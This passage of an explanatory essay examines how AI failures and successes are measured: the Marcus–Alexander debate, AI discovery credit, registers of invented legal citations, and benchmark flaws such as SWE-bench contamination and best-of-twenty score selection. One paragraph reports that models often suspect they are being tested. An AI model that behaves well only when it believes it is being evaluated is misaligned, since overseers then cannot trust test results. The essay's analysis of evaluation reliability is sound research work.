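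As the result spread, people dropped the qualifications, and the percentage circulated much as the pizza glue example had. Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026) called the mistakes lies. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, applied the error rate to "search results" without mentioning a benchmark.

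### Alexander and Marcus on what failures mean

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded to the Oumi result by comparing AI search to a car that goes out of control 10% of the time. Marcus had been collecting failures long before AI Overviews existed, and in 2022 he and the blogger Scott Alexander argued with unusual care about what such collections prove.

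It began in January 2020, when Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had completed absurdly. Given a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. Later that year Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for the next model, GPT-3. Given a story about someone who drank cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, GPT-3 produced a continuation in which the person was now dead.

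Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly one marks, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on failures of the original GPT-3. He also tried a similar example each time, a small version of Castillo's method, and found no sign that OpenAI had patched the individual prompts. His argument went roughly as follows:

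1. Marcus offers particular failures as signs that language models lack something essential to intelligence.
2. Later models of the same basic design, only bigger, get those prompts right within a year or two.
3. A bigger model of the same design could not fix a failure that came from a limit of the design.
4. So the listed failures are no evidence of such a limit.

He added that there might still be a limit. A chatbot from the 1960s could get better at greetings and still have no real intelligence.

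The second premise was too strong by Alexander's own figures, because the newer model still failed at least two of the first nine prompts and one of the other six outright. He blamed several of these failures on ambiguous wording, and the model did better when he rephrased those prompts as plain questions.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up. But Davis had noticed that Alexander re-tested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he could find improvements but not relapses. This matters because the models' answers vary from run to run. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly, it will fail 60 of them on average. If the same model is run again on those 60, it will get about 36 right, which looks like progress, but it would also get about 36 of the 90 it had passed wrong.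 When Davis re-ran all the questions from the article he wrote with Marcus, he found fewer wild answers and some corrections, but also some backsliding.

Marcus's main reply was that fixing individual failures does not fix the underlying type of failure. He and Davis had grouped GPT-3's failures into categories such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he saw no reason to think that any newer model had solved any of these categories. He argued that the models failed because they had no internal model of the world, only ever-larger records of how people use words. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of new failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

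Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it. That was sensible, but it also shows how little the bet would have settled. Two experts who can choose any prompts will find failures in almost any imperfect system, and would find them in most people. Marcus mentioned better measures in passing, when he allowed that there might be fewer howlers per attempt, or that it might take three paragraphs to break the model instead of one. If anyone had tracked the number of attempts needed for each new failure, the two men could have argued about measured results. Marcus and Davis did at least publish all of the roughly 150 examples they had tried on GPT-3, so readers could see how many attempts the failures came from.

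In a second essay, Alexander disputed the inference that a model lacks an ability because it fails at some tasks. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a model of the world. This is also an anecdote, but one child is enough to challenge the claim that nothing with a model of the world would make such mistakes. He also argued that if GPT-3 did better than GPT-2 mainly because it was about a hundred times larger, its remaining errors could hardly prove that larger models would stop improving. Early failures are about as likely whether or not scaling eventually reaches a limit, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. He described himself as close to 50-50 on whether scale would be enough.

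In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had offered his examples as evidence, not proof. He also cited stronger evidence than his lists of errors: a study by 442 authors that tested models on a large, fixed collection of tasks. It found that bigger models improved on many tasks but not all, and concluded that some would need new approaches. The researchers had not picked each task to produce an embarrassing failure, so a lack of progress on these tasks is stronger evidence than another list of errors.

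The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that the two were partly answering different questions: whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does, and whether making such models bigger is the way to build better AI. On the first question, a failure that no competent adult would make counts against GPT-3 as a theory of the human mind. It still counts after engineers build a model that avoids it, much as studying aeroplanes teaches us little about how birds fly. Used this way, a failure tests a hypothesis and is not a forecast. As further evidence, Pinker noted that GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, or roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children use language well after three years. He also observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except to show off, though people now use its successors for both.

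Alexander was right about the individual items. Leading chatbots now have no trouble with the trophies or the fruit juice, and the same companies' models now work on research mathematics. Marcus was right that new failures would keep turning up, from misread clocks to bad advice on whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Alexander also gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, "for example" by beating a ten-year-old on such questions. A current model would very probably beat the child on Marcus's lists, but it still makes embarrassing errors.

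The deeper disagreement remains open, partly because its terms are vague. Marcus gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would need a fundamental change of approach and an 80% chance that it would need explicit manipulation of symbols. Alexander gave 60% and 34%. Today's systems make these estimates hard to judge. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Lean is a symbolic system, and Marcus favours combining such systems with language models. Alexander could reply that Lean checks proofs, and that the hard part was finding them.

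### Who gets credit for a discovery

Companies choose which successes to show the public. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the mathematical results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. An existence proof does not establish how often AI makes such contributions or how much of the work people did.

The second of these became a public dispute in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its agents had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA data. The system resembled CRISPR, the repeating pattern in bacterial DNA that much gene editing relies on. Anthropic said that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists" and that nobody yet knew what the system did. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*,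 reported that about 950 agents took part and that the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that the finding matched unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The headline of The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), however, suggests a story about copying.

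If Anthropic's denial is correct, the overlap makes the finding less new but more credible, since two groups reached it separately. The overlap doesn't show how much the scientists contributed. People can steer such a search by choosing the database, deciding which odd patterns to examine further, or telling the agents when to stop, and an expert's "high-level direction" might be worth months of a novice's work. The full instructions and logs would help outsiders judge the scientists' contribution, as would a repeat of the search directed by someone who doesn't know what there is to find. Until then, the case is good evidence that Claude and expert biologists can find such a system together, but weak evidence of what Claude can do alone.

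### Counting solved problems

Mathematics has long lists of open problems that people wrote down before any AI attempted them, so an AI's success rate can be measured instead of argued from single successes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new results at once. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems and that the release covered 372 of them, or about 9%. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the rate of complete success was about 6%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

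An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45%. The drop to 6% does not necessarily mean the model got worse, because the rate depends on which problems are on the list. Anyone quoting either figure should say which list it describes. A research mathematician would find it astonishing that a model solved 6% of major open problems, but neither percentage is relevant to an engineer who needs a calculation done correctly every time.

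*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a list of open problems that no AI company had chosen. It ranked the problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. Unlike the announcements, the post specifies which problems it counts and over what period, and it applies the same rule to the years before AI, so readers can see how unusual the half-year was.

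Even this rate shows only how many famous problems were solved, not how many attempts failed along the way, and it includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. Companies also have good reason to try the most famous problems first, so the rate for obscure ones could be quite different. A change of status from "open" to "solved" is also not always a new discovery. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 111 of them as solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some of these had been solved years earlier.

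A count like this can also test common claims about AI's successes. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that disprove a conjecture, made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. A reader who remembered a few famous counterexamples could easily have believed the common claim that AI is mainly good at finding them.

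## Registers of invented court citations and other AI failures

Nobody can list an AI system's failures in advance, so people who want more than single anecdotes collect them as they come to light. They compile a *register* of all the cases they can find that meet a stated rule. A register gives the number of recorded failures but usually not the failure rate, because nobody counts the uses that went well or the failures that went unnoticed.

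The best-known register of AI failures concerns courts. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and chatbots sometimes invent decisions that sound real. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. ChatGPT had made up at least six of the decisions the brief cited. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

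### How a case enters Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on legal "hallucinations", the usual name for false or invented AI output. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and calls this a judgment call.

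An invented citation gets into the database only if the person filing the document misses it, an opponent or the judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. If lawyers checked their briefs less carefully, the number of cases would rise even if chatbots invented no more citations than before.

Registers of the same events can also differ in how many cases they list. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three registers in early June 2026. Charlotin's listed 1,058 cases from the United States, while Lexis and Westlaw, legal research services that put warnings on such decisions, had 889 and 797. The post adds that all three include only cases in which someone was caught and the judge reported it.

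### The fall in 2026

In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reported on 23 November that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases and that the quarterly number had fallen during the year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

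Whether there are "that many" depends on the comparison. About 720 of the American cases in June came from federal courts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson put the number of civil cases pending in federal courts in 2025 at 633,000 in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, so there was roughly one recorded case for every 900 pending. Even if courts had caught only a tenth of the inventions, there would be about one for every 90. This crude comparison supports Charlotin on how many lawsuits are affected, but it doesn't show how often a brief written with AI contains an invented case, because nobody knows how many briefs people write that way.

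Other writers have used similar figures to argue that the problem is getting worse. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI models and missing legal sources, says "the cases keep growing" and cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters in October. A running total can never fall, so its growth is not evidence of a rising rate. The paper also reports that 1,264 of those matters dated from 2026, more than from all earlier years together. The yearly number had therefore clearly risen, though the rate could still have fallen during 2026.

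Other possible explanations for the fall include delays in recording cases, changes in detection, subtler errors and changes in who uses AI.

The database's totals give an estimate of the effect of delay. Of its 2,334 cases, 944 are from before 2026. Adding the 462 from the first quarter of 2026 and a proportional share of the second quarter's gives about 1,630 decisions made by 17 May 2026. The database contained only 1,455 on that date, so Charlotin must have added about 175 of those decisions later, around five weeks' worth.

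If as many cases were missing in November, and all of them dated from the fourth quarter, that quarter's pace would be 5.4 cases a day, the highest of the year, so the figure of 117 is not evidence of a fall. The third quarter's figure is less doubtful but not final, since 59 late additions would raise it to the second quarter's total. A fair comparison would be between the third-quarter cases known in late November and the first-quarter cases known in late May. The difference between the first two quarters is small enough that it could be chance.

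Detection may also have changed. The UNC post describes a Westlaw alert that was set up to find new cases but stopped working when Westlaw reworded its warning. A register that relied on that alert would have shown a sudden drop in cases even if briefs had not improved. Filers may also be catching more invented citations themselves. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million real ones. If such checks explain the fall, Charlotin is right about the tools, but the models may be inventing as many citations as before.

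The third possibility is that false descriptions of real cases are replacing invented cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations. After opponents pointed out invented quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the decisions. Charlotin includes such errors when a judge identifies them, but finding them requires reading the decision, not just looking up the citation.

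Changes in use are harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, reports that one AI detector's estimate of the AI-written share of complaints from Santa Clara County, California, varied between 10% and 98% with its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from before ChatGPT and filings from Charlotin's database, in which AI had almost certainly played a part. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. With more AI-assisted documents reaching the courts, one would expect more recorded inventions. If the number really fell, the rate per AI-assisted document probably fell further, which would favour Charlotin's explanation or better checking.

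### Error rates from samples

Researchers can find out whether the models themselves have improved without waiting for anybody to get caught. They can put the same questions to several systems and check every answer.

Legal research companies had advertised "hallucination-free" citations from tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up real documents before answering. The best-known study of this kind, the preregistered *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and their Stanford colleagues (2024), tested this claim on tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These rates refuted the advertising and gave lawyers an idea of how much checking they would have to do. The figures describe products from 2024 and are now out of date.

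A successor study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026), tested eight research set-ups, none of them a commercial product. Each combined one of two search methods with one of four language models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The test had 317 questions on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the set-up and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support.

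Even a sampled rate depends on what the researchers count, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different figures for the same system and both be accurate. The set-up with the fewest hallucinated claims on data protection law got 1.5% of its claims wrong. But its average answer made about 18 claims, and 20.1% of its answers contained at least one wrong claim. That share falls to 10.7% when counting only claims that the reference material contradicted.

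In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight generations of the default model for free ChatGPT users. They gave each model the same 92 requests to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

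Between 2023 and 2025, the models' error rate fell while the number of court cases in which invented citations were caught rose steeply, probably because many more people were using AI for legal work. The number of cases, whether it rises or falls, is therefore poor evidence of how much models have improved.

Newer tests support Charlotin's explanation. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked whether the sections they cited existed. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. The worst model, a small one that anyone can download, invented 53% of its citations. By the rule of three, finding no inventions in 6,157 citations implies an upper limit of about 0.05% on the rate of invention, but the citations came from only 500 questions and so were not fully independent. They were also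 to statutes, while the typical invention in Charlotin's database is a court decision. The test checked only whether a section existed, so a real section cited for the wrong point would pass.

Better models have therefore plausibly reduced inventions, at least among people who use the best ones, but many people use other models. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), those who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots, and a litigant without a lawyer may well have used a free one. Someone could test Charlotin's explanation by repeating the 92 requests with each free model released in 2026.

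### Confirmed, suspected and disputed entries

Matthew Lee, a barrister in London, keeps a similar tracker for the United Kingdom but includes more kinds of case. On 28 October, Lee (2026) announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the tracker had reached 100 entries. They include confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related incidents of false citation. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly, and that 100 entries are not necessarily 100 separate judgments.

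Lee provisionally classified 64% of the entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers and 18% as mixed or unclear. As Lee says, these percentages do not establish comparative rates. Calculating those would require knowing how many documents each group filed. If people without lawyers had filed 90% of the documents and lawyers 10%, lawyers would have about two and a half times as many entries per document. If each group had filed half, people without lawyers would have about three and a half times as many. The first split is plausible because many of the entries come from tribunals where people often represent themselves.

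The United States has a rough base rate. About 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026 involved people without lawyers. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of court records, found that people representing themselves filed 16.8% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term level of about 11%. If these figures were comparable, self-represented people would appear in the database about seven times as often per case as lawyers. But the 60% also includes state courts and earlier years. Judges may also check self-represented people's citations more or less closely than lawyers', so the ratio of how often each group gets caught may differ from the ratio of how often each makes the mistake.

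Lee still regards hallucinations as a significant problem. In February 2025, Lee knew of two or three British cases, considered even those significant, and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. Instead, the tracker had 76 entries in early September, when Lee (2026) published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 eight weeks later.

This growth doesn't contradict the fall in Charlotin's figures. Lee counts entries by when they were added to the tracker, whereas Charlotin's quarterly figures appear to go by the date of the decision. Lee's inclusion rule is also broader. The two can also both be right about how serious the problem is. Invented citations may affect a tiny share of lawsuits and still be significant, because each one takes up judges' and opponents' time.

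Compilers sometimes don't follow their register's rule. On 4 December 2026 the Supreme Court of Nebraska decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted insufficient checking and couldn't explain how the citations got there, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the citations came from.

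The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included *State v. Smith* among the 48 documented incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. It entered generative AI as the system involved, even though the entry correctly summarised the lawyer's denial. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their origin. Under those rules, the case should not be in the tracker, although it would fit Lee's rule for British cases as a suspected or disputed case, and Charlotin could include it under his exception.

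The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part. But false citations are older than chatbots. Liu and colleagues point to a court filing from 2009 with a made-up citation. Their AI checker also found citations with mistyped volume numbers in briefs written before 2022. Anyone who assumes that every false citation comes from AI will count some human errors as AI failures.

Automated checking can greatly overcount fabricated citations. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. After its author re-examined the papers' source files, the figure fell to about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fabrications were errors in extracting and classifying the references. When real fabrications are that rare, a checker that wrongly flags one genuine reference in 100 will produce about seven false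 alarms for every fabrication.

### Warnings without rates

Drug regulators have used registers of this kind for decades. Doctors and patients send in reports when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. The reports can give an early warning, but they can't show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported, some reported cases have another cause, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

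They can still look for a pattern by comparing reports with one another. Suppose that 20 of 200 reports about a new antibiotic mention a torn tendon, but only 1% of reports about other drugs do. Tendons come up ten times as often as expected:

(20 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.01 = 10

This *proportional reporting ratio* is a reason to investigate, but patients who take the antibiotic do not necessarily have ten times the risk. The ratio can rise because a newspaper story prompted people to report torn tendons, or because people report few other problems with the drug.

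The same method could help test whether subtler errors are replacing invented cases. Charlotin records whether each decision concerned fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresented cases. If misrepresentations made up a growing share of entries, that would suggest the errors were changing, even though nobody knows the total number of briefs. It would not prove it, because judges may have started reading the cited cases more carefully.

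The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, covers AI harms and near misses, from wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition to chatbots that gave dangerous advice. Its editors group reports of the same event into one incident, so a failure that 50 newspapers covered counts once. But most of the reports are news stories, so what gets in depends largely on what interests news editors and readers, as it does with viral failures. The incidents also vary widely in size. One may be a single wrong answer and another a fraud with thousands of victims, so a yearly total is a poor measure of how much harm AI does.

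Registers are better at revealing new kinds of failure. After the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning, both Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text and added links to the citations in it, which led to other invented cases. Both services removed the text within days and added disclaimers. The problem was clearly worth fixing even without an error rate. Liu and colleagues used decisions about false citations to identify five kinds of error, including wrong page numbers and slightly altered quotations, and built a test for AI citation checkers from them.

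The registers also help readers judge severity, since an entry usually includes what happened next. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, more than 20 times the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. Larger penalties mean worse consequences for lawyers, but they may reflect judges' dwindling patience as much as worse errors.

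A fuller register would make trends easier to measure. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office, to show how widespread the problem is. This would reduce the gaps between registers, much as mandatory crash reports do for driverless cars. But calculating a failure rate would also require a count of all filings prepared with AI, which even a complete list of sanctions would not provide.

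Finding the rate would require checking documents that nobody had complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports such an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, with a conservative estimate that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Courts could learn a good deal from a much smaller audit that checked every citation in 1,000 briefs drawn at random each year.

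## Benchmark scores and other headline percentages

Unlike registers of failures, benchmarks record the total number of attempts, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate. But a score can still mislead because it depends on choices people make at every stage, from collecting the questions to publishing the result.

### How a score is made

Somebody had to collect the 1,000 scheduling questions behind the vendor's 95% score. The cheapest source is existing material, such as exercises from a course for receptionists, but its writers had another purpose. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. The receptionists' exercises may similarly include only patients who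 know what they want.

The testers then write the instructions and choose, for example, whether the model may look at a calendar. Letting a model work through the questions step by step can alone raise its score, as it did with GPT-4o. With agents, the result also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. Epoch AI warns on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page of results on a coding test, that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. The same model could therefore score differently before and after the upgrade.

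Next, a person or program has to mark the answers. The most common method is exact matching, in which a program compares each answer with a key. If the key lists "16:00", the program may reject "4 pm". If it rejects one correct answer in 20, a perfect model will score 95%. A lenient program can also accept wrong answers, so the vendor's 95% could understate or overstate the model's accuracy.

Averaging benchmark scores can give a small test a surprising amount of influence. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined an equal-weight average of GSM-8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042. GSM-8K supplied under 9% of the questions but about 91% of the chance variation in the average. Scores on shorter tests vary more by chance, and equal weighting did nothing to offset this.

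Finally, the developer decides what to publish. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe what was in the test, so nobody outside the company can check whether the test is any good.

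### What 445 benchmarks measured

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale has high construct validity as a measure of weight but very little as a measure of fitness, however precise its readings.

Critics were making this point about AI before ChatGPT existed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compared benchmarks of "language understanding" to a museum in a Sesame Street book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They objected to presenting a finite set of tasks as a measure of general ability, though they did not deny that such benchmarks were useful.

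Bean and colleagues checked how well benchmark designers deal with this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. A language model screened out most of these, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522. The experts kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

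| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it is a valid measure | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Random selection of at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Statistical tests or margins of error when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so two tests with the same name may measure different things. The low figure for statistics is the most troubling for anyone comparing models, because without a margin of error they can't tell a real lead from chance.

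Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore approximate. The review also excludes tests that companies publish outside conferences, including many of those in launch announcements. The reviewers checked many areas, so their finding that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one is less damning than it sounds.

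The review ends with eight recommendations. Designers should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, disclose the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors and justify the test's relevance. Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM-8K and conclude that it is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They consider it weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

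Tests of conduct, such as whether a model will cheat, are harder to validate. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) recommends governing AI through inquiry because benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

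### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Contamination and faulty marking led OpenAI to abandon a benchmark that it had created and that much of the industry relied on.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a real bug or requested change from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before programmers dealt with it. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else. Some tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable test of whether models could solve real software problems. According to Ganhotra, the scores became a regular part of launch posts, sales decks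 and companies' plans for adopting AI.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected flaws in the models or in the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

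The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it describes only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose for being hard. It equals 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would already be close to it.

But models were solving some of the nearly impossible problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31. One of the 31 required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

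This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a reader couldn't tell whether 80.9% was too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a different test, SWE-Bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted five months. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit in which AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, the same week OpenAI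 released a new model.

If about 30% of the tasks were broken and a model passed 80.3%, it must have passed some of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Others had unstated requirements that a model might guess or remember.

OpenAI has a stake in how people measure its models, though in both cases it discredited tests on which its own models did well. Outsiders can't fully check the audits because OpenAI, as Ganhotra points out, did not say which tasks it considered broken. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that covers faults, hidden requirements and checks for leaks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. With that trail, anyone could recalculate the old scores without the broken tasks.

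### The best of twenty

Even a sound test can produce a flattering score if a developer runs it many times and reports only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings, and companies advertise their positions on its leaderboard.

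The researchers examined records of two million of these contests and found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in early 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They could not see the private versions' scores, so they did not establish how many points Meta gained.

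Researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena under different names to see how much luck could affect the ratings. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of direct contests, and each rating had a margin of error of around 20 points. A company that published only the better result would have gained four places without improving its model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but anyone allowed to enter the same model twice could repeat the experiment.

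To see how the advantage grows, suppose a developer has 20 equally good variants of a model. Each has a true score of 70, meaning the average it would get over endless repetitions of the test. Single results vary around that score by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly the noise in a test of 500 questions.

If the results follow a bell curve, any one variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 73. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.933²⁰, or about 25%, which leaves a 75% chance that at least one scores 73 or more. The same calculation for every possible score, not just 73, gives the average result of the best variant. It comes out at 1.87 standard deviations above the true score:

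70 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 73.7

The developer can truthfully report a score of 73.7 for a model that would be expected to get 70 if anyone tested it again.

This calculation treats each variant's luck as independent, which exaggerates the effect. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together without putting one further ahead. If *ρ* is the correlation between the variants' scores, the gain of 3.7 points is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). In one family of closely related models, Yang and Chen estimated the correlation at 0.46 if individual questions are drawn at random, and at 0.92 if whole subjects are. The best of 20 variants would then average about 72.7 or 71.1, respectively.

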